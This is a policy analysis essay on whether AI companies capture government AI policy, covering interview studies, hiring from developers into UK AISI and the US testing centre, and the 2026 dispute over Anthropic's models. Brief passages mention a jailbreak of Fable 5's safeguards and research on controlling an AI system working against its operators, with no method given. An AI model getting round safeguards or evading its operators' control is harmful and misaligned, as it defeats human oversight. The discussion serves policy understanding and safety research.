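Much of this influence happens in private, so for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked people who work on AI policy what they had seen. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, including one with a group. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at think tanks in the EU and Britain. They did not contact anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI.

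Wei asked the experts what AI regulation should achieve and what the companies wanted. Wei then showed them a table of ways to influence policy, asked which mattered most and whether any were missing, and requested examples. Wei and Ezell drew up a list of codes for the answers. Their two co-authors independently applied it to the anonymised transcripts, and Wei and Ezell then refined the codes and settled disagreements by discussion. They describe the coders' agreement as very high but give no statistic.

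| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund and collaborate with researchers who inform policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select information | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical or social standing | 7 |
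| Media capture | Influence coverage that officials read | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, invitations or prestige | 4 |
| Information overload | Send more material than officials can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay or disrupt the process | 1 |

Agenda-setting includes telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, and publishing company safety policies that become the starting point for regulation. It also includes turning a political argument into a technical one. The former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the military knows far more about them and can always produce new ones. The staffer also thought that extra technical expertise in congressional offices, some of it funded partly by companies, sometimes makes the most extreme regulation less likely.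 Wei and colleagues note that more moderate rules are sometimes better.

Most of the experts who feared capture expected it to produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. One of them said developers weren't yet seeking protection from competitors because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses, which was a better argument in early 2024 than it is now. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars. This seriously weakens Sacks's argument, at least at the frontier, because the cost alone already keeps most startups out.

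Some of the experts didn't see the revolving door as a major issue, while others expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret. Nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance. Most did not think American AI policy was already captured, although many worried about how much influence the companies had.

These counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed any policy. The sample wasn't random, and the table may have reminded experts of channels they wouldn't otherwise have mentioned. Many of them compete with companies for officials' attention, so they may notice corporate influence more readily than its benefits. The study deliberately left those benefits out. The experts named 14 goals for regulation, and only the prevention of harm came up in more than seven interviews, so they would often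 disagree about whether a given policy went against the public interest. Wei and colleagues add that their results may not apply to international institutions. They also warn that companies sometimes make self-serving accusations of capture, and similar caution seems reasonable when a venture capitalist argues on behalf of startups.

### What later work has added

Metcalf (2025), in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, thinks too few people have warned about the capture of AI safety rules in particular. Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, and describes the harms that captured safety rules could cause. Public support for safety regulation doesn't remove the danger, since companies could exploit rules that most people want. Metcalf argues for caution because the field has "enormous potential" for capture, but doesn't claim that capture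 has already happened.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, say that regulatory capture is happening and call it an emergency. They sorted the tactics they found in earlier research and reporting into 27 mechanisms, then read 100 news articles and marked 249 instances. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that it conflicts with the national interest. The articles came from around the EU's negotiations over its AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, according to a summary, also titled *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by the team's research group, the AI Accountability Lab. The study therefore bears more directly on international bargaining than the interviews did.

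But the total depends on what journalists chose to report and on a broad definition of capture. One of the two largest categories covers breaches and contested readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law, though a company can break a law without having captured the people who wrote it. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

So far, little evidence from AI policy supports Wendy Wagner's fear that companies bury agencies in technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This fits the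 interviews, in which one expert mentioned overload and nine mentioned companies managing what officials could find out. Citations don't show what a company left out of its comment or told an official privately, so the study doesn't settle whether withholding works.

### From a shared outlook to a national position

For dependence to tie a government's international position to AI companies, officials who learn about AI from the companies must come to see the technology much as the companies do. That outlook must then determine which problems and remedies the government takes seriously. Finally, the government must argue in international talks for something it would not otherwise have sought.

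There is some evidence of a shared outlook. The status of technical experts and executives, one of the routes that Kwak described, came up in seven interviews. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) writes that since 2022 many policymakers worldwide have come to believe that removing safety oversight will bring security through AI dominance. Companies have told officials similar things. But politicians who worry about China could have reached this belief on their own, and the companies could have been repeating what officials already wanted to hear.

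There is better evidence that companies influence the agenda. Experts raised this influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, and Yew and Judge quote companies asking legislators to wait for better tests. But a company can put an idea on the agenda without persuading governments to accept it.

There is least evidence for the step from agenda to national position. Wei and colleagues studied American policy, and Tran and colleagues studied comments to American agencies. Birhane and colleagues looked at news from around the summits, but did not trace what any delegation proposed back to a company. None of these studies follows an idea from a company briefing into a government's negotiating instructions, or compares those instructions with what officials had wanted before the briefing.

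The reception of Amodei's plan is also a problem for this view. The US government relies on Anthropic for access to some of the most capable models, yet an adviser to the President dismissed the company's main request as capture. A supporter of the view could reply that the administration listens to other companies that want less regulation. That may be true, but it would mean that a government can depend on a company for knowledge without adopting its policy.

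## The view that company experience lets governments judge for themselves

People who defend hiring from AI companies think it makes governments less dependent on those companies. An official who doesn't understand the technology has to believe what a developer says about its models. Someone who used to build such models has a better chance of noticing when the developer is wrong or leaving something out.

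### Starting from one researcher

In mid-2023 Britain had almost nobody who could do this. When Ian Hogarth joined the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that June to chair its AI taskforce, only one of the department's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which later became UK AISI, quoted a remark that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had made in May: "there's no one in the government who could get it right". A government that accepted Schmidt's view would have had little choice but to let the companies write the rules.

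In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak pointed out that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety, and said governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". The government's AI taskforce had already begun hiring. Within 11 weeks its researchers had more than 50 years of frontier experience between them, some of it from DeepMind and Microsoft. Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) puts the total at 168 years by January 2024 and treats this number as the institute's core measure of performance. The taskforce paid less than industry but wrote that it could "compete on mission", Computer Weekly reported.

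*Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on requiring government approval for frontier models, gives the basic reason for this hiring. It is hard to imagine an agency reliably repeating a developer's experiments or checking its arguments without serious technical expertise. But the paper also suggests that an agency could manage with fewer specialists, perhaps by requiring the rarest skills only of senior supervisors and having academics advise on particular projects. So the case for having experts in government is stronger than the case for hiring them from the companies, although few academics have worked on the largest models.

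UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model, which was announced in April 2026. Germany's cybersecurity agency only had conversations with Anthropic, which taught it something about how the model worked but gave it no way to verify what it was told, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Britain's access may owe as much to its early agreements with the companies as to its staff, but access would have been of little use without people who could run the tests. Those people have also published findings that reflect badly on the companies, beginning with the weak safeguards described in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

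### Why Irving left Google DeepMind

Geoffrey Irving joined UK AISI from Google DeepMind in April 2024. Irving explained in *Why I joined AISI* that he moved partly because safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. Every existing safety method still had important problems to solve before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had known about many of these problems for years. Irving thought that most people in the companies, including the leaders, meant well, but that market forces constantly pushed them to put speed ahead of caution. Governments that understood the risks could help everyone coordinate on safer choices.

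Irving also expected to be more useful in government. Technical work close to policy was even shorter of people, especially senior ones, than other safety work. Of the many people Irving consulted, all but one recommended the institute. Safety research inside a company also speeds up AI in general, which had made Irving uncomfortable.

A recruit like this brings technical skill and some knowledge of how companies make decisions. Most of Irving's early work at the institute was on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Officials who have studied how such arguments fail are better able to question a developer's safety case.

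In 2026, when announcing that he would soon leave the institute, Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he had seen "many examples" of technical research informing important policy choices, most of them out of public view. He could describe one international example. Within days of his arrival, the institute asked him to help word the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies, so that the technical details were right. Without someone like Irving, officials might have had to ask the companies whether the wording made sense, but he had just come from a company himself. He doesn't say what he changed, so readers can't tell whether his advice made the promises stricter or easier to keep.

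Irving's account of research on AI control (containing an AI system that may be working against its operators) supports this view more clearly. When UK AISI began this research, no developer had such defences in place, so the institute's researchers had to invent some, then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind. Irving doesn't claim that the institute was responsible, but his account suggests that former company researchers can use public money to study a danger before the companies have dealt with it.

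Both of Irving's essays invite readers to apply for jobs at the institute, so they were unlikely to be very critical of it.

### Reich's case for expertise in government

Rob Reich, the philosopher who worked at the American institute, had no technical training and had not come from a company. He argues for bringing technical and political knowledge together. A legislature could easily pass a law requiring digital watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated material, but legislators can't write the technical standard. Reich argues that nobody will be able to enforce the law unless legislators work with people who can write the standard. A treaty clause on watermarks would presumably have the same problem.

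Reich thinks he was about the institute's fifth employee, and he was hired on the same day as Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. By the summer of 2024, the team had grown to between 20 and 25 people, funded only by leftover departmental money. At a staff retreat, a colleague thanked everyone for giving up higher salaries in industry. Reich objected that this was not a sacrifice. They were working for a democratic government on what he considered the most consequential technology of the century, and he thought this was plainly the better job.

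Reich wanted the institute to turn testing into a science whose results others could replicate. Companies already did what they called red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, but he thought each company largely made up its own version. He also wanted public bodies like the institute to have some protection from party politics, much as the Federal Reserve does.

Reich's experience suggests that a government can assemble real expertise for very little money, though it may also lose that expertise quickly. ABC News reported that by November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research. Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) called in October 2026 for the government to start rebuilding its expertise at once.

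### Why a minister might want an official whom companies can persuade

Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, uses a formal model to argue that it is often a mistake to want officials whom companies can't influence, as most people who worry about capture do. The model has a political principal, such as a minister, who wants a certain policy; an agent, the official who makes the policy; and an interest group, such as an industry, that wants a different policy.

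Nobody is sure what any policy will do. The interest group can spend money on rent-seeking, which only draws the official's preferences towards its own, or on producing information, which does the same but also makes the effects of policy less uncertain. That helps the minister too.

A good study is expensive, and much of the benefit goes to other people. If the official's preferences never change, the group gains only from the reduced uncertainty, which may not justify the expense. If the study will also bring the official a little closer to the group's position, the group has more reason to pay for it. The minister then gets better information, but policy moves towards the industry's position. The minister can correct for this by appointing an official who starts out more opposed to the industry than the minister is.

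This example is simpler than Tai's model and uses invented numbers. Suppose the minister wants policy at 0 and a company wants it at 4, where higher numbers mean looser rules. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and what they want, plus 9 for uncertainty. A study would reduce the 9 to 3, but doing it would add 10 to the company's loss. If the official is open to persuasion, the study also moves the official one step towards the company.

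| Official's starting position | Open to persuasion? | Company's gain from the study | Does it pay for the study? | Final policy | Minister's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 6 | No | 0 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| 0 | Yes | 7 + 6 = 13 | Yes | 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| −1 | No | 6 | No | −1 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| −1 | Yes | 9 + 6 = 15 | Yes | 0 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

In the bottom row, the official starts five steps from the company and ends four steps away. The company's loss from distance falls from 25 to 16, a gain of 9, and it gains another 6 from the lower uncertainty. The company therefore pays for the study, and the minister gets exactly the policy he wanted, with better information. Of the four officials, the strict one who won't listen is the worst.

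Tai uses "capture" for any such change in an official's preferences. Carpenter and Moss would not call the bottom row capture, provided the minister wanted what was good for the public.

Irving somewhat resembles the official in that row. He could understand a company's evidence, and he had left the industry because he thought it was moving too fast, though he was hardly hostile to it.

McCarty's model seems to suggest the opposite, because its firm withholds information when the agency disagrees with it. But that firm expects officials to use what they learn against it, while Tai's interest group expects its information to bring the official closer to its side. AI developers could reasonably expect either response, depending on the official and on how bad the results are.

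Tai (2013), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, adds that an agency whose preferences differ from a political leader's can sometimes get better information from an outsider than the leader could. This would be a reason for a prime minister to let UK AISI question the heads of AI companies before calling them personally.

### Where the model may not fit AI

The minister benefits only if evidence is what persuades the official. Suppose that in the last row of the table the company could get the same one-step move by spending 2 on hospitality, and that the official would move no further. The company would choose hospitality over the study, since its net gain would be 7 instead of 5, and the minister's loss would go back up to 9. The prospect of a well-paid job could have the same effect.

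An official may also stay persuaded after the original question is settled. If the same official faces a series of similar questions, and each study moves them permanently by one step, they will have reached 2 after three studies, halfway to the company's position. A fourth study would gain the company only 9, so it would stop paying for studies, and the minister would then lose 13 on each new question. By the seventh question, the minister would have lost more in total than with the official in the top row, who never listened. Replacing officials regularly would limit this drift, but it would also lead more of them to look for jobs in industry.

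Tai also assumes that the group's information reduces uncertainty, which may not hold if a developer shows only some of its results or doesn't fully understand its own models. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* warns that regulators may find it impossible to tell whether private interests have biased what industry experts tell them. This is a reason to employ people who have worked inside the companies, but their knowledge goes out of date, since someone who left a developer two years ago has never seen how it trains its current models.

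In the model, an official with strict views gives the industry more reason to provide information. But a developer that voluntarily lets officials test its AI models can instead stop doing so, and even experienced staff can't examine a model they don't have. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes UK AISI as "highly effective", but the institute's way of working depends on seeing models before their release, and that access has been under threat. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute a chance to test it first, and the British government did not criticise the company directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

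Finally, the minister has to be able to choose between candidates. So few qualified people will work for a government salary that ministers may have to take whoever applies, and they can't easily tell how strict a candidate really is. A minister who already wants what the companies want also has no reason to appoint a sceptic.

### The assumptions that recruits bring

The main objection to hiring from the companies is that recruits may bring the companies' assumptions about which risks matter. A former developer might be good at testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but never ask whether the government should also study what AI does to wages.

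Irving's own experience gives some support to this. When he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he would want to do was better done inside an AI company, which has more computing power and deeper access to the models. He later called this "a bad take" and blamed it, a little harshly, on his "AI lab blinders". He now thinks safety teams in companies try only a fairly narrow range of approaches, partly because of "groupthink". If one of the field's leading researchers brought such an assumption into government, other recruits probably did too.

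The reply is that Irving changed his mind after he moved to UK AISI, where he worked with civil servants, lawyers and policy specialists. His fellow research directors came from Oxford, and one of them, Chris Summerfield, joined to lead work on AI's effects on society. Mixing company recruits with people from other backgrounds may therefore be a better remedy than not hiring from companies.

This reply is reasonable but limited. Irving changed his mind about how and where to do safety research, but his advisory work at the institute still focused on catastrophic risk. His example therefore doesn't show that time in government changes people's views about which dangers matter most. Counting years of frontier AI experience also doesn't encourage an institute to hire people who would raise other dangers, such as labour economists or civil liberties lawyers.

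Some of these assumptions didn't come from the companies. Reich recalls that in the mid-2010s the people most worried about AI belonged to a small, philanthropically funded community and talked about human extinction. Later they spoke of "catastrophic risk" instead and built demonstrations of how AI could help someone make biological weapons, which got the attention of national security officials. Reich says he can't name anyone who planned this change, but he thinks it influenced what governments later worried about. If so, a ban on hiring from AI companies would not have kept these priorities out of government. They may also have been the right priorities, since a biological attack could kill a great many people.

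## The view that political leaders set the line

Experts can influence a government only if its leaders act on what they say. Some observers of American policy think leaders often don't, and that it therefore matters less whether the experts came from AI companies. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre has some of the best technical staff in Washington, but that nobody in the government or the companies is legally required to listen to them.

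The change of president in 2025 supports this view. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, joined the centre under Joe Biden and still leads its AI safety work. The centre also still tests models much as before. But policy changed a great deal. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the centre, he complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

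A leader who overrules the experts may still be influenced by the industry. The leader may be restraining AI companies, but may also be favouring one company over another or listening to a chief executive who has better access than the experts do. The American events of 2026 include examples of all three.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. According to Transformer, the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) instead reports that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department decided to appoint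 Chris Fall.

Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon because it would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government had told federal agencies to stop using the models and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before given an American business.

If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because of experience at a leading AI company. That is awkward for people who think such experience brings influence and for those who want governments to use it. But the White House doesn't seem to have objected to company experience in general, since Christiano kept his post. Disfavour towards one company explains the removal better than a wish for independence from the industry. None of the three accounts mentions a rival executive asking for the removal. Fall's career had been in government science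 and at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation.

### The halt to published assessments

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. About a week later, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials behind the instruction. Others in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

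OpenAI had publicly called for a stronger centre the week before, so at least one leading developer did not get what it had asked for. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains a letter in which Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre resume publishing. Budd pointed out that the centre's reports on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid them.

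The halt could still have suited American developers, whatever OpenAI said in public, because it kept unfavourable findings about their models private. It also had a plausible security purpose, since a detailed report on how well a model attacks computers could help attackers.

The centre still published some findings. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cites its July assessment with UK AISI, which found that the safeguards of the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Publishing a Chinese model's faults while keeping quiet about American ones helps American companies as a group. But this is only one report, and Khanna also complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, an omission that is hard to explain as a favour to American industry.

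### The restrictions on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It was a public version of Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations. Anthropic had added safeguards to Fable 5 meant to keep users from exploiting that ability. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, or a way round the safeguards.

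*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico account, cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering a request from the administration for feedback.

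Bessent, Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met other senior officials the next morning. In three calls that day, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and much less serious than one that would remove all the safeguards, but he did not persuade Bessent or Cairncross. A White House official said the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that they felt they had "proof". According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models, without details of the threat. A senior official told Politico that the administration had begged the company for hours to cooperate.

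That evening Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick had called Amodei at Trump's direction. When Amodei called back and realised that the letter meant taking the models offline, Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

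The type of letter made it easier for a few leaders to act alone. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that it was an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. S&P Global (2026) reported that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

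It is unclear how much the testing centre contributed. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities and that his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline, but that their results had little influence. Cai and Haslett name seven officials who joined the calls with Amodei, none of them from the centre. Kessler, however, testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and said this kind of assessment was the centre's job.

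Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). If so, officials changed their minds within three days, and the obvious new information was Amazon's report. But the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls because Anthropic had widened access to Mythos, and officials suspected that one of the new users, a South Korean telecoms company, had links to China. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the decision to these suspicions. So Jassy's access to Bessent probably sped up the decision, but it may not have been the main reason for it.

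There is a good case that the export controls on Anthropic show the government's independence from industry. The government took away the best product of a company worth $965 billion just as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions because the models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and defenders needed them. The decision also hurt the government's own programme to promote American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Defense One (2026) reported that even some of the NSA's analysts were due to lose access to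 Mythos.

But the letter applied to only one company. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about every developer's most advanced models, and the experts wrote that rival models had the same weakness. Fortune (2026) reports that anonymous senior officials repeatedly portrayed Amodei as arrogant and aloof during the dispute, a portrayal Anthropic contested. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if perfect safeguards were impossible, an "attitude fix" by the company might be enough. If so, personal relations mattered a great deal, and a more agreeable company might have kept the same model on sale.

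There is less reason to think the administration was trying to help OpenAI. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), signed by five U.S. senators, says that OpenAI also limited access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, on June 26 after discussions with the administration. Amazon isn't an obvious beneficiary either, because it is a large investor in Anthropic and stood to lose money.

Political leaders had decided whether Anthropic could offer its models, but experts had more say in how the restrictions ended. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem, but government specialists at the centre and the NSA judged the first changes inadequate, and the company had to make more. Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick let a limited group of organisations use Mythos again while reserving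 the right to change the list "at any time". The department lifted the controls fully on June 30. Politics still mattered at this stage. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed the department to help restore access.

The dispute also showed that the government doesn't have to rely entirely on developers' goodwill. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June order.

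Other governments have no such tools, and the decision affected them too. The British MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying. A government outside the United States may therefore depend on American politicians as well as American companies for its knowledge of the most advanced models.

### Fall's resignation and the White House reporting line

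When Chris Fall resigned on July 20, a Commerce Department official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but the department's April statement had called Fall "the next Director" and mentioned no limited term. Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason for the departure. Khanna's letter asks why the White House "ousted" both Fall and Burns, but the department described Fall's departure as a resignation.

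No public evidence connects Fall's departure with any company, so we can learn little from it about industry influence. It did weaken the centre. The department promised a new director within weeks, but ABC News found the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

In the autumn, Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies and, days later, announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Bessent and Vice President JD Vance (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The executives had access to the President that the centre's researchers lacked. The order of events doesn't show that the executives asked for the force or influenced its design.

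Reuters, citing the news site The Information, said on October 12 that the three officials due to move from the centre to the White House would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. Six months earlier, Lutnick had already invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal.

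Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps more money, from being closer to the President.

The critics have some reason to worry, since Cairncross helped stop the centre from publishing. But he also rejected Amodei's arguments in June, so he does not defer to every AI company. He might be more likely to suppress a finding because it embarrassed the administration than to protect a company. Suppressing it could still help the companies, especially as Trump asked them in September for "tremendous self-policing" and the White House hasn't said how it will monitor them.

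The hopeful reading is also reasonable. In June the centre apparently had test results but no place in the calls where leaders decided what to do, and a direct line to the White House could change that. UK AISI kept publishing while Jade Leung was also advising the Prime Minister, which suggests that an institute can be close to a leader without keeping quiet. The American centre is less certain to get more money, because Congress sets its regular budget. A good test will be whether the centre publishes an unfavourable assessment of a model from an American company that the White House likes.

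### Where leaders get their technical beliefs

Leaders who overrule experts still rely on beliefs about the technology, and the view that politics decides doesn't explain where those beliefs come from. In June, many came from companies. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak, and Anthropic had repeatedly said that models like Mythos were too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards. Officials accepted Anthropic's warning but rejected its assurance that the safeguards were good enough. The clearest sign that leaders also used the government's own expertise is that the NSA checked Amazon's findings.

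Political leaders' broader beliefs may also owe a good deal to industry. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, both Silicon Valley figures, as key architects of the administration's AI agenda. By June Sacks had stepped back from daily work and Krishnan was about to leave, but Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser, was continuing their approach. So a president can ignore former AI researchers at the testing centre and still take much of his policy from people who made their careers in the technology industry. Cairncross's head of policy was also planning to leave, which would further reduce the administration's technical expertise. With fewer experts of their own, leaders have more reason to rely on executives who call them.

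The view also explains dramatic decisions better than details. A president can order a model offline in an afternoon, but won't have time to settle which models an international agreement should cover or what an inspector could check. Specialists are likely to keep much of their influence over these questions, as they did when they judged Anthropic's repairs.

This view may not apply as well to other governments. The evidence comes from a few months of one unusually personal administration, and much of it is from anonymous officials with reasons to defend their own part in events. In Britain, Andy Burnham has credited both UK AISI and the leading labs with helping persuade him to act.

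## Whether people who change sides change policy

The three views lead to different expectations about officials who used to work for a frontier developer or might like to. If dependence ties governments to the companies, these officials should be easier on the companies than their colleagues are. If company experience helps a government judge for itself, they should be tougher, or at least better at finding faults. If political leaders decide everything important, it should make little difference who the officials are.

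Nobody seems to have tested this on AI officials. Economists have tested similar ideas on patent examiners, securities lawyers and bank regulators, and their results seem at first to contradict one another.

### How many people have moved

UK AISI, the American centre and the EU AI Office have not published how many of their senior technical and policy staff came from frontier developers, or how many left to join one. UK AISI mentions "senior alumni" of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its more than 100 technical staff, and one of its job adverts, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, adds Anthropic, but neither says how many there are. UK AISI's total staff is also uncertain. Transformer reported about 250 people in August 2025, some 90 of them technical. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report in The Star, gives roughly 100 employees,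 which probably excludes non-technical staff.

In Brussels, most staff in the AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to a Commission reply to Parliament reported by Agence Europe. That doesn't show who used to employ them. Transformer names two recruits, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. At least two people moved from the AI Office to UK AISI in 2025, so some of the movement is between governments.

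The American centre's staff may be the hardest to count. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers guest-researcher arrangements as well as federal jobs, so a list of employees would miss people like Rob Reich, whom Stanford paid. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, the British and American institutes both made hiring people from frontier companies a performance indicator. If so, both presumably kept a tally they could publish.

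Departures are even less well documented. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, went to Anthropic, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*. Paul Christiano, who led the centre's AI safety work, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026 while remaining a government adviser. But newspapers are more likely to report a move to OpenAI than a move to a university, so a few well-known cases don't show how common moves to AI companies are.

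The most useful public list is the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), which had 98 names on August 3. The project searched for people who had held senior posts under Biden, judged by job title and responsibilities, and now worked for an AI company or sat on its board. It defined AI companies as firms that depend significantly on AI, and included chip makers, consultancies, lobbying groups and venture capital firms. By Dardari's count, 22 of the officials had gone to OpenAI and 14 to Anthropic, together a little over a third of the total, and nine had gone to Meta.

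Because the researchers looked only for officials who had joined the AI industry, the list can't show what share of senior officials did so. It also leaves out Trump's officials. The people Dardari names mostly worked on defence, diplomacy, homeland security or chip manufacturing, not on testing models. The researchers accept that the Trump administration may have pushed some of them out of government, but argue that they could have found work outside AI.

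### What the movers had done in office

People's influence on policy is easier to judge from what they decided or drafted than from their job titles. Dean Ball is the clearest recent example of someone who wrote national AI policy and then joined a frontier developer. As a senior adviser in the White House science office, Ball was a main author of the AI Action Plan, which President Trump announced in July 2025. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, reported that Ball would start at OpenAI on July 6, 2026. He leads a new team there, Strategic Futures, which studies the risks of advanced AI, its effects on jobs and how AI companies and governments should relate to each other.

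The plan also guided the American testing centre, which sought outside experts to help carry it out. Ball therefore helped set the agenda of the body that tests models from OpenAI, his new employer. But he was an adviser, and Trump decided to adopt the plan. Nearly a year passed between the announcement and the new job, and Dina does not report that Ball discussed working for OpenAI while drafting the plan. He had also published his own proposals on governing AI in 2025, so OpenAI may have hired him for opinions he already held. In that case, his move would not show that the prospect of a job changed the plan.

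Officials who left the Biden administration had worked on other issues that AI companies care about. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology and national security policy at the National Security Council, went to Anthropic. So did Joel Meyer, who had set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force and now runs Anthropic's work for civilian federal agencies. OpenAI hired two people from the office that subsidised American chip factories, including Morgan Dwyer, who oversaw the building of a $39 billion investment portfolio. Molly Montgomery, now a director of public policy at Meta, had been the closest of these officials to international talks, as a deputy assistant secretary of state for Europe. Dardari argues that such people could help the companies under a future Democratic president, but doesn't identify a decision in which any of them favoured a later employer.

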